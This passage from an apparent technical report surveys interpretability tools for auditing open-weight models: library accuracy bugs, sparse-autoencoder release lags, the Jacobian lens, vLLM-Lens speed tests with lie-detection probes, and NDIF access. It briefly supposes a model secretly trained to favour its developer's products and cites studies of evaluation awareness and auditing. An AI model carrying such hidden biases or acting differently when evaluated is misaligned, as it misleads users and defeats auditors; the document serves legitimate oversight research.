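GLM-4.7-Flash had a similar problem. Its settings specify which pairs to use, but TransformerLens ignored them when it recomputed attention. On a tiny model with random weights, the largest difference in a component was only about 0.005, though still 50 times the tolerance. This shows that the size of an error on random weights is a poor guide to its effect on a trained model.

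The wrong Llama 3.1 setting in TransformerLens 2.8.0 also concerned position encoding. At that time, contributors had to copy every such setting. In TransformerBridge, Hugging Face's code reads these settings, which makes this mistake less likely. The ERNIE error could still happen because the bridge applied the rotation itself.

Other models besides Llama 3.1 also had accuracy problems in the older system. In the notes for version 2.2.0, in Safety's copy of the changelog, the maintainers urged everyone to update immediately because the release "greatly improves model accuracy across the board". Among other changes, a contributor had rewritten the GPT-2 code to match Hugging Face's exactly. Discrepancies had remained in that code even though GPT-2 was heavily used as the library's standard example.

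### Formats that adapters could not load

In some cases, contributors couldn't test the file a developer had published. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 restricts most of its weights to three values (−1, 0 and 1), and the main download packs several of them into each byte. The contributors instead tested a version with ordinary 16-bit weights, which scored 100 in phases 1 and 2.

Mistral published the main versions of Ministral 3 in FP8, an 8-bit format that Transformers couldn't convert automatically. The contributors tested a 16-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter model, and it passed.

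These results show that the adapters handle the two architectures, but not that the packed or 8-bit files give the same answers as the 16-bit ones. A researcher who wants to examine the main download still has to compare the two versions.

### How far the original code protects against errors

TransformerBridge keeps Hugging Face's code, so most of this testing might seem unnecessary. Larson argued in his announcement of version 3.0 that any difference between the old reimplementations and that code was a potential source of bugs, and there should now be far fewer differences.

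For models with unprocessed weights, the test results largely support the claim that the instrumented model matches the original. Many of the new adapters gave exactly the same scores as the original, with a difference of 0.0. An adapter that only reads each component's inputs and outputs has few opportunities to change the result.

The protection is weaker when TransformerLens recomputes a step to give researchers more hooks, which is how the ERNIE error arose. A similar error occurred with BitNet, which normalises attention's result just before applying attention's last matrix. The first version of the adapter left this normalisation out of its recomputation, and its scores were off by hundreds. Each recomputed component therefore needs its own test.

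Altering the weights carries a separate risk, as AFMoE and StarCoder2 show. HookedTransformer applied this processing by default, but researchers now have to turn it on with `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens's migration guide recommends the function for older analyses that depend on processed weights, such as measuring how much each part of a model contributes directly to a token's score. A researcher who follows this advice may use the less-tested configuration without realising it.

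A researcher can check her own copy before she starts her analysis. She can run a few dozen prompts through Hugging Face's model and TransformerLens and compare the scores, then turn on compatibility mode and compare the log probabilities and the loss. In that mode, log probabilities are a better measure than scores because one processing step deliberately shifts all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. An error as large as AFMoE's would show up on the first prompt. The test needs enough memory for the full model, but she needs that for her analysis anyway.

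## Release dates of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Models with the same architecture can share an adapter but not a feature dictionary, because each feature is a direction in one model's activations. Even if TransformerLens can load a new model on its release day, someone still has to train a dictionary for it. The support lag at level 5 therefore depends more on whether anyone is willing to do the training than on library code.

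### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. If x is an activation, such as the residual stream after one layer at one token, the encoder computes a list of feature values f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W and b terms are trained parameters, and σ sets small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. For Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, chose the parameters that minimise

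L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in f)

averaged over billions of activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features.

Suppose a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4.1). The first two features together reconstruct it exactly. The third alone, at a strength of 5.08, gives (3.048, 4.064), a squared error of 0.0036. With a penalty of λ = 1 per active feature, the loss is 2 for the exact reconstruction and 1.0036 for the approximate one, so training favours the single feature. The small difference this discards may be noise or something an auditor wanted to see.

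*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, limits the number of active features another way, by fixing it in advance. Each SAE keeps the 50 or 100 largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), this helps researchers trace a computation because, if they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear.

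To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, researchers first run the model over a large amount of text and collect its activations. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. For one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from 8 billion tokens took up about 100 TiB. They stored the activations to train several SAEs on the same data, because regenerating them would have cost far more than the disks. A group that trains only one SAE can skip the storage and use each batch as the model produces it.

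Training comes next, separately for each layer and site (the residual stream, the attention output or the feed-forward output). On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion activations take

8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

or about a day. A small group could probably afford that once or twice. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if one counts versions with different sparsity. The project stored about 20 PiB of activations and used more than 20 percent of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Its successor for Gemma 3 required about 110 petabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), roughly five times as much.

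The features then need labels, and there are too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline in which language models write the explanations and other models can score them. He, Shu and colleagues (*Llama Scope*, 2024) tested a sample of features from their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B by sending GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly. When they checked some features by hand, about 10 percent had no discernible meaning. Any list of active features will therefore probably include some that the consumer researcher can't interpret.

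### Publication dates

Most well-known dictionaries come from a few groups. Google and Alibaba trained suites for their own models. Zhengfu He and colleagues, at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes, used public text to train theirs for a Meta model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for two Llama models, and Andy Arditi trained a set for gpt-oss-20b. The table gives each lag from the publication of the model's weights, and "by" again marks the latest possible date.

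| Model | Weights published | Dictionary published | Lag | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | by 8 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 (Gemma Scope) | at least 23 days | all in the 2B and 9B models, three in the 27B |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not found | October 2024 (Llama Scope) | not found | all |
| Llama 3.3 70B | by 23 December 2024 | 10 January 2025 (Goodfire) | at least 18 days | one |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not found | by 21 April 2025 (Goodfire) | not found | one |
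| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 (Gemma Scope 2) | 282 days | all, in five sizes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | by 8 August 2025 (Goodfire) | at most 3 days | one |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | by mid-November 2025 (Arditi) | about 100 days at most | not found |
| Qwen3 | by mid-November 2025 | 30 April 2026 (Qwen-Scope) | at least 5 months | all, in three models |
| Qwen3.5 | by 18 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 (Qwen-Scope) | at least 12 days | all, in four models |
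| Gemma 4 | by 3 April 2026 | none from Google by August 2026 | at least 120 days | none |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on the day TransformerLens added the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the library's users got the model and its dictionary together. A model's developer can start work on dictionaries, as on model code, before outsiders can. AI Beat (2026) is the source for Qwen-Scope's exact release date.

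The shortest known lag is 3 days, for Goodfire's first SAE for gpt-oss-20b. It covers only layer 15, and its name suggests it was made for a hackathon. The longest is 282 days, for Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten models (five sizes, each in a base and a chat version). The consumer researcher can use Goodfire's SAE to list the features active at layer 15, which may be enough for a first look. To trace the developer's name from the prompt to the recommendation, she needs SAEs or transcoders for many layers.

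Choosing the wrong date can also change the measured lag. Outsiders could not download the Gemma Scope 2 suite until December 2025. Its technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, which would give a lag of 188 days, but the paper cites work from October.

Some popular models still have no comparable suite. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offered only the suites for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. None of the suites in the table covers Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Smaller dictionaries for these models may exist, because anyone can upload an SAE to Hugging Face without announcing it. One such upload, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has SAEs for all 64 layers of a recent Qwen model, but each was trained on only 110 million tokens, all from coding. An auditor interested in product advice couldn't rely on them to have learned the features she needs.

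Google may not continue the Gemma Scope series. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team wrote that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, although it hoped the suite would be useful to others. Google could still release a suite for Gemma 4, but auditors can't count on one.

### Downloading, loading and browsing

To use a published sparse autoencoder or transcoder, a researcher has to load its files alongside the model, usually with SAELens, or find it on Neuronpedia, which shows the text that activates each feature. The dates of the files' release, SAELens support and the Neuronpedia listing can be months apart.

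By 27 December 2025, eight days after the release of Gemma Scope 2, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face named SAELens as the library to use. This is good evidence of planned support, but it doesn't prove that every file loaded. The sample code in the instructions for the 4-billion-parameter chat model has placeholders for the release and SAE names.

Making all the features available to browse took longer. On 28 January 2026, 40 days after the release, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that feature pages and labels for some models were still missing, and that they expected to finish by 14 February. The delay is understandable, since the suite has more than 64 million features across its ten models. Neuronpedia's listing dates the suite to December 2025, before these pages and labels were complete.

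The gap was much wider for Llama 3.3 70B. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) offered access to the model's features through Goodfire's paid infrastructure on 23 December 2024, and Goodfire published the SAE itself on 10 January 2025. The SAE became browsable on Neuronpedia about ten months later, according to the site's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Neuronpedia labels this release February 2025, so its labels don't reliably show when people could first use a dictionary on the site.

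The later date matters most to auditors without much hardware. Few people can run a 70-billion-parameter model at full precision, but Neuronpedia lets visitors send it short prompts and see which features become active. The site doesn't offer this for every model. Visitors can read about the Qwen-Scope features for Qwen3.5-27B, for example, but can't test them on their own prompts because the page doesn't allow live runs.

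Hosted access can also end. According to a February 2026 note in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated its SAE demo and API. Auditors who relied on the API had to find another tool, but those who had downloaded the open SAEs could keep using them.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, researchers can train a dictionary on the residual stream, on the combined output of the expert block, or on the output of each expert. The Qwen team used the residual stream for both of its MoE models. This method is the same as for any other model, because each token has one vector of fixed length, whichever experts processed it. For the MoE models, the team also released a set of wider SAEs, with 128,000 features instead of 32,000, to capture finer detail.

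A dictionary for each expert would cost far more. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 experts each, so it would need

40 × 256 = 10,240 SAEs

instead of 40. With 8 experts active per token, each one processes one token in 32 on average. To collect 8 billion activations per expert, the researchers would have to run the model on about 256 billion tokens of text.

Training on the block's output keeps the number at 40 and separates what this layer adds from what earlier layers wrote. It still doesn't show which expert was responsible. A researcher can find that out without a dictionary for each expert, because the encoder is linear until it applies σ. If w is the encoder's row for one feature, expert i adds

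g_i(x) w · E_i(x)

to that feature's value. In the earlier example with router weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the experts produced (4, 0) and (−1, 5). For a feature with w = (1, 0), the first adds 2.4 and the second subtracts 0.4. This requires the experts' separate outputs, which she has to recompute from the weights.

Qwen-Scope includes only residual-stream SAEs, so it can't show which site works best in an MoE model. The evidence from dense models is mixed. He et al. found that residual-stream SAEs generally performed best on sparsity, reconstruction and the effect on the model's predictions. Lieberum et al. found that residual-stream SAEs damaged predictions more than SAEs trained on attention or feed-forward outputs. They suggest this is because one block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output changes the stream very little. If that is right,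 SAEs on expert blocks could do little damage to predictions without describing the experts well.

### Reusing a base model's dictionary

Developers usually train a base model on general text and then fine-tune it into the chat version that most people run. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, so anyone auditing their chat versions would have to reuse a dictionary trained on a model with different weights.

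He and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions and measuring how much the model's loss rose. With one SAE from a middle layer, the loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. These increases lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 15 and 9 percent. The other SAEs they tested also transferred without significant degradation, except those at the last layer. He and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in the chat model to the chat data, which seemed less sensitive to errors, so the difference doesn't mean that the SAE fits the chat model better.

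For a more direct comparison, Lieberum and colleagues trained some SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with the base model's SAEs on 1,024 chat responses. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly the model uses its old features, while also adding some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

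Those new features could be what an auditor is looking for. If a company taught its model to favour its products during chat training, a dictionary made before that training may have no feature for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the missing feature raises the loss by 1 on one token in a thousand. The average loss then rises by only 0.001, which is easy to miss next to 0.090. A reused dictionary is good enough for exploring a chat model, but finding no suspicious feature in it is weak evidence that the model has no unwanted behaviour.

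Fine-tuning the SAEs as well is a better shortcut. McDougall and colleagues further trained the SAEs for each base Gemma 3 model on responses from the chat version, which was faster than training from scratch. An outside group could do the same with Qwen-Scope.

He et al. also tested their SAEs, which were trained on 1,024-token passages, on longer texts. The reconstruction error was 12 percent higher in the last part of 8,192-token documents. It had levelled off by then, which is encouraging, but 8,192 tokens is only a sixteenth of a 131,072-token prompt.

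An SAE trained on one model generally doesn't work on a separately trained model. Often the two models' activation vectors have different lengths, so the SAE won't run. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a Llama SAE would accept Qwen's activations without an error, but the results would be meaningless because each model learns its own directions. One may represent a brand name as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and an encoder that detects the first returns zero for the second. He and colleagues cite evidence that different architectures learn similar features, but a researcher would have to learn a translation between the two sets of directions before applying one model's SAE to the other.

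### Probes and the Jacobian lens

An auditor may not need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAE suites are expensive compared with probes and steering vectors. A linear probe for a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has 4,097 parameters, while the smaller Llama Scope SAEs have about 268 million. Once any tool can extract the model's activations, the consumer researcher can write a few hundred prompts, half of them involving the developer's products, and train a probe on her own computer.

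Unlike a probe, though, a dictionary can suggest what to look for. In an example from the Qwen team, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by activation, found one for Chinese text near the top and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. But the Chinese was visible in the original answer, so a probe or steering vector for Chinese might have worked as well. An example where a feature revealed a problem that wasn't visible in the output would make a stronger case for dictionaries.

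McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list this as an open problem, asking whether there are practical tasks on which SAEs can be compared with simple baselines, and how well SAEs do on them.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, offers a compromise. Like a dictionary, it can bring up concepts that the auditor didn't name in advance, but it needs much less data. For each layer l, it uses a matrix J_l that estimates how a small change in the residual stream there would affect the residual stream near the end of the model, averaged over many prompts. The researcher multiplies an activation x by this matrix and converts the result into token scores in the usual way:

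token scores = unembed(J_l x)

The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Neuronpedia shows this with a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The lens ranks "spiders" highest, although the model answers without writing the word. The consumer researcher could use the lens at the point where a recommendation forms to check whether the developer's name appears.

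According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, about 100 prompts are enough for a useful first lens, and the released lenses use 1,000. Even if each prompt had 1,000 tokens, a released lens would use a million tokens, compared with 8 billion for a typical Gemma Scope SAE. The difference in computing time is smaller, because estimating J_l requires derivatives as well as activations. Fitting a lens still needs a GPU.

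Lenses take few resources to fit, which has already shortened the wait for some models. *jspace lenses* provides lenses for two models in the Gemma 4 family, for which Google has published no dictionary. One of these lenses was fitted on 100 prompts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers Qwen3.6-27B.

Unlike a dictionary, the lens describes every activation in terms of single tokens, so it may miss a pattern that no one word captures, such as a habit of listing a rival's faults first. It also uses one average matrix for all prompts, which can be a poor approximation for an unusual prompt. Someone still has to fit a lens for each model. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and has asked volunteers to contribute lenses for larger models.

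## Speed and scale benchmarks on very large open models

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its weights would take

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000 GB

An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, usually has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s. An auditor can't always study a smaller model instead, because researchers have found behaviour in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 that they didn't find in smaller models.

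Most hook-based tools run Hugging Face's Transformers code, which generates text roughly ten times more slowly than the serving engine vLLM, according to the developers of vLLM-Lens, a competing tool. Much of the difference probably comes from how vLLM organises the work rather than from the model code. vLLM can also run a model's Transformers code, and its expected speed is then within 5 percent of a dedicated vLLM version, according to vLLM's *Supported Models*. When one answer in a batch finishes, for example, vLLM gives its place to another prompt, while a fixed batch runs until its longest answer is complete.

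Researchers often worked around this by generating answers in vLLM, then running them through Transformers in a second pass to collect activations. This is slow, and the activations come from a different implementation of the model than the one that generated the answers.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices in each layer among several GPUs, which all work on the same tokens. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a block of consecutive layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.

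In vLLM, tensor parallelism usually runs within a single machine (node) and pipeline parallelism runs between nodes, according to Red Hat's *distributed inference with vllm* (2025). For two nodes with eight GPUs each, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends splitting each layer across the eight GPUs in a node and dividing the layers between the two nodes.

Tensor parallelism makes some activations much easier to reach than others. Suppose two GPUs share a feed-forward block, and their halves of the matrix produce (1, 2) and (3, −1). The GPUs exchange these results, and both end up with the sum, (4, 1). Both then have the same residual stream, so a tool can read it from either one. If the tool changes the residual stream, it has to make the same change on both GPUs to keep the copies identical. Individual neurons and attention heads are harder to record because each GPU has only some of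 them.

### How vLLM-Lens works

vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. PyPI's *recent updates for vllm-lens* (2026) dates its first release to 13 March 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 14 April.

Suppose the consumer researcher wants to record activations for one prompt and steer the model on another, while a colleague asks the same running model ordinary questions. PyPI's *vLLM-lens* describes three stages:

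1. The researcher adds an instruction such as `output_residual_stream` or `apply_steering_vectors` to her generation request. The plugin intercepts the request, attaches any missing PyTorch hooks and sends the steering vectors to the processes that run the model, typically one per GPU.
2. vLLM combines tokens from all three requests into one batch, and the plugin looks up which belong to whom. If the recorded prompt has 100 tokens, the steered answer is adding 1 token and the colleague's prompt has 50, the batch has 151 vectors. The plugin records the first 100 and adds the steering vector to the next one only.
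3. The plugin compresses the recorded activations without loss and keeps them in the computer's main memory. vLLM often computes a few tokens past the end of an answer, so the plugin discards the activations for those and returns the rest with the answer.

The plugin also works with Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations. An auditor can question a model and apply a probe to its activations in the same run, without loading a second copy.

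Another option is an activation oracle, a version of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. In the example on PyPI, the researcher records an activation, inserts it into a new prompt and switches on the oracle's extra weights for that request. The consumer researcher could ask which company the activation relates to. However, someone has to train the oracle for that model first, and its answer could be wrong.

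### Speed on a single GPU

In April 2026, the developers compared vLLM-Lens with three alternatives. Each tool generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. The last column shows how long each tool would take if vLLM-Lens needed 10 minutes, a figure invented for illustration.

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens | Example |
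|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Transformers with plain hooks | 8.1 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| nnsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) | 10.6 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 | 7 hours 28 minutes |

Recording cost little: vLLM-Lens was about 20 percent slower than vLLM without any recording.

nnsight's result is surprising, because it also ran on vLLM and still took longer than Transformers. The developers blamed problems that a pending nnsight update addressed, and the batching they had to use to avoid running out of memory. In a provisional test, the updated code matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the 10.6 figure is probably out of date.

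TransformerLens's default of 4 bytes per number may explain part of its result. At that precision, OPT-30B's weights take 120 GB, compared with 60 GB at half precision. For TransformerLens and plain Transformers, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fitted in memory, so a tool that needs more memory runs smaller batches and takes longer. It's unclear whether they tested TransformerLens 2 or version 3.0, which came out the same month.

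The developers ran the benchmarks on Isambard, a British computing cluster for which they had already tuned vLLM-Lens, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured their tool. Even if the tuning had doubled its speed, vLLM-Lens would still have been about four times as fast as Transformers without it. The developers expect a larger advantage in real audits, where different prompts need different operations, but they didn't measure that here.

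### Running a trillion-parameter model

A second test covered five models on nodes with four H100s each. The developers applied three lie-detection probes to 371 samples from a role-playing dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Nodes | GPUs used | Time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 min 58 s | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1 min 56 s | 8 |
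| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3 min 22 s | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5 min 43 s | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4 min 26 s | 71 |

The largest model took little more than twice as long as the smallest, but used eight times as many GPUs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the Kimi run would cost about $3.55. The auditor would pay more than this because she also has to download and load the model while the GPUs are reserved.

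She also needs 16 connected GPUs at once, which is harder to arrange than a few dollars of computing time. According to vLLM's guide, every node must have the same software and the same path to the model. Slow connections between nodes can also reduce speed, especially if a single layer is split across nodes.

Only vLLM-Lens completed this test. nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on multi-node set-ups, even with small models and little more than 100 samples. The results show that vLLM-Lens can probe very large models quickly, but not how much faster it is than other tools at that size.

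Sixteen 80 GB GPUs have 1,280 GB of memory, too little for Kimi K2.5's weights at 2 bytes per parameter. The developers must have used a lower-precision copy, as they did for GLM-5. TransformerLens requires full-precision weights, so vLLM-Lens lets auditors examine some copies that TransformerLens can't load. A company may serve these same files to its customers, although someone with a laptop would probably run a much smaller build.

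### What vLLM-Lens leaves out

vLLM-Lens exposes only the residual stream, which is enough for levels 2 and 3 but not for level 4.

In version 1.1.0, researchers have to edit the plugin's source code to add a hook elsewhere. Its developers say AI coding agents can do this fairly easily. The developers were also working on a more general interface, and they recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for work that needs more flexibility.

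Another plugin, from IBM, lets users write their own components for collecting and analysing a model's internal values (IBM Research, *vLLM Hook*). Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, give the same reason for building it: serving engines offer limited support for reading and changing these internals.

Activations from vLLM may also differ from those in Transformers, because vLLM has its own code for most popular models. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes two faults in version 0.20.0, released in May 2026. One broke gpt-oss on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs when the model was split using tensor parallelism, and the other made DeepSeek V4 much slower on some hardware. The vLLM project now tests selected large models every night for speed and for accuracy on maths, reasoning and function calling.

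Those tests can catch a model that starts giving wrong answers, but they don't compare its activations with Hugging Face's. Before using a probe trained in Transformers, the consumer researcher should check that it gives similar results in vLLM.

### Dependence on vLLM versions

vLLM announced "day-0" support for Kimi K3 and TML Inkling, so in principle a researcher with a compatible plugin could have read either model's residual stream on the day it came out.

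However, the plugin has to work with the version of vLLM that supports the model. At the time of the vLLM-Lens benchmarks, nnsight's vLLM integration worked only with vLLM 0.15.1. If a new model needed 0.16, a researcher could run it in vLLM immediately but had to wait for an nnsight update to inspect it there. This is a second source of delay, even though neither nnsight nor vLLM-Lens needs the kind of adapter TransformerLens does.

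vLLM changes quickly. It has released a new version every two weeks since November 2025, according to Luu, and its developers merged 1,918 code changes in June 2026 alone. vLLM had reached version 0.29.0 by 9 September, 14 numbered versions after the one nnsight supported in the spring.

vLLM-Lens is exposed to these changes too, because it relies on vLLM's internal records to match tokens to requests. In version 0.22.0, for instance, vLLM moved DeepSeek V4's code to a separate package and began using a new system for running ordinary Qwen3 models by default. Like updates to Transformers, such changes can break a plugin, but the regular schedule at least lets plugin developers plan their own tests and updates.

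vLLM's ability to run Transformers code can shorten the wait, since a model doesn't always need a dedicated vLLM version. In a June 2026 copy of the documentation, this option covered mixture-of-experts models and ordinary or sliding-window attention. It didn't cover the recurrent layers in hybrid models, so those still needed their own vLLM code.

### nnsight's vLLM version

nnsight lets a researcher use the same style of code on vLLM as on Transformers, with a wider choice of internal values than vLLM-Lens offers. In the April comparison, it supported tensor parallelism but not pipeline parallelism, which made it less suitable for models that span several machines. The vLLM-Lens developers also found it difficult to debug because nnsight first turns the researcher's code into a graph of operations and then runs that graph alongside the model.

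The January 2026 release of nnsight accepted vLLM 0.12 or later and pinned the version of Triton, a GPU programming tool, to keep vLLM stable, according to release notes from NDIF, the project that maintains nnsight. Version 0.8.4, published on 23 November 2026, still includes a vLLM wrapper. nnsight's PyPI overview doesn't list compatible vLLM versions, so a researcher would need to check the package's requirements before choosing it for a new model.

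### NDIF: large models without your own GPUs

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models on its own computers and lets researchers inspect them through nnsight. Northeastern University developed it with the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, and the US National Science Foundation funds it.

A researcher writes her experiment on her own computer and sends it to a model that NDIF has already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman et al. explain that for very large models, NDIF uses tensor parallelism, runs the researcher's changes on all the GPUs involved and returns the combined results. Several people can share the same loaded model, and a job may take only a fraction of a second. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a browser tool.

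In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means that NDIF loads them on request. An April copy of NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed gpt-oss-20b. None of these five models came out in 2026, but others may be available, since the full list is on a separate status page.

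NDIF's hardware limits which models it can keep loaded at once. It has one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four older A40s each. The H200 node has about 1,128 GB of memory, which isn't enough to hold both Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter) and DeepSeek-R1 (671 GB even at 1 byte per parameter).

NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free key and says all models are "open for public use", but *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. If NDIF applies the stricter rule, a consumer group in Germany would need a US collaborator. The group could still use nnsight on its own hardware, since the software is available worldwide.

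NDIF originally chose which models to host, but it has been giving users more control. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) announced that a future release would let users deploy any Hugging Face model, and invited applications for a pilot. By April 2026, its home page offered "on-demand" deployment of models, including checkpoints (copies saved during training). If this works for new architectures, eligible auditors no longer have to wait for NDIF to select a model. NDIF's servers still need enough free memory and a version of Transformers that can run the model.

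## Audit case reports: what outside auditors can inspect

Support lags would matter little if nobody ran new models at home, or if auditors could inspect them just as well in some other way. The claim that slow tools leave the newest local models uninspected rests on three premises:

1. Many people run recently released models on their own machines.
2. Outside auditors depend on interpretability libraries to inspect those models.
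3. Auditors have no adequate substitute while a library lacks support.

The conclusion is ambiguous because "inspect" can mean examining a model's behaviour, such as by asking it 400 questions and counting the answers, or examining its internals, such as by reading its activations. If the conclusion covers both, one good behavioural audit of a new model is a counterexample. If it covers only internals, plain PyTorch hooks already count as a partial substitute.

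### How many people run new models locally

Download counts fit this question badly, although they are the obvious evidence. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, which together had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, or about 2 million per model on average. These totals are cumulative, so they favour older models. For example, a hypothetical model with 50,000 downloads a month would reach 1.2 million in two years. A new model with 300,000 downloads in its first month would have only a quarter of that total, despite being downloaded at six times the rate.

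A download count also doesn't show whether the file went to a laptop, a company's server or an automated test that fetches the same model every night. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise. Even a precise count can mislead as a measure of how many people run assistants on their own computers, because it includes models built for other purposes. The most downloaded model in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) was a classifier that detects sexual images.

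Some new models attract heavy interest immediately. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. An unofficial mirror of the model's page, *GLM-5*, saved soon after the release, shows 177,505 downloads in the previous month. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 372 GB even at half a byte each. The developer's instructions in *GLM-5* split the model across eight GPUs in the SGLang serving engine. Most of those downloads probably went to servers.

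The premise is plausible for smaller models, which fit on ordinary computers, but these counts can't confirm it. A better measure would be the number of people who ran each model in a given week, grouped by the model's age.

### Quantised builds

People who run a model at home often use a quantised build in llama.cpp or Ollama. A model with 35 billion parameters takes 70 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, which is more than most home computers can hold. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes about 17.5 GB. An auditor who uses TransformerLens examines the 70 GB version.

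A quantised build can give a different answer from the original model. Suppose the original scores a product by subtracting one weight from another, 0.37 − 0.22 = 0.15, and recommends a rival product that scores 0.18. If the quantised build rounds weights to the nearest tenth, the first product's score becomes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the rival's score stays at 0.18, the quantised build recommends the first product instead. Real formats round less crudely, and many of the errors cancel because a model adds up thousands of such terms, but close decisions can still change.

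An auditor can check whether a model's preference for its developer's product survives quantisation by putting the same questions to the original and quantised versions. If the product wins 62 percent of comparisons in one and 61 percent in the other, the preference has probably survived. Her explanation of the preference is harder to transfer, because she can't read the quantised version's activations with the same tools. This would be true even if every library supported every model on its release day.

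### The tools and models that auditors choose

Published work on model internals often uses models that are no longer new. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, used Llama 3.3 70B for its main experiments. That model had been public for at least 13 months when the paper came out in February 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, published in August 2026, trained probes and steering vectors on six models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3-Nemotron families. The Gemma 4 model had been out for about four months.

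These two studies are too few to represent the field, and library delays are only one possible reason for the age of the models. Experiments take months to run and write up, and researchers like to use models that others have already studied. Sheshadri and colleagues did depend on older work for their sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool, which used the dictionary Goodfire had trained for Llama 3.3 70B. Their steering vectors needed only the residual stream, which plain hooks can provide.

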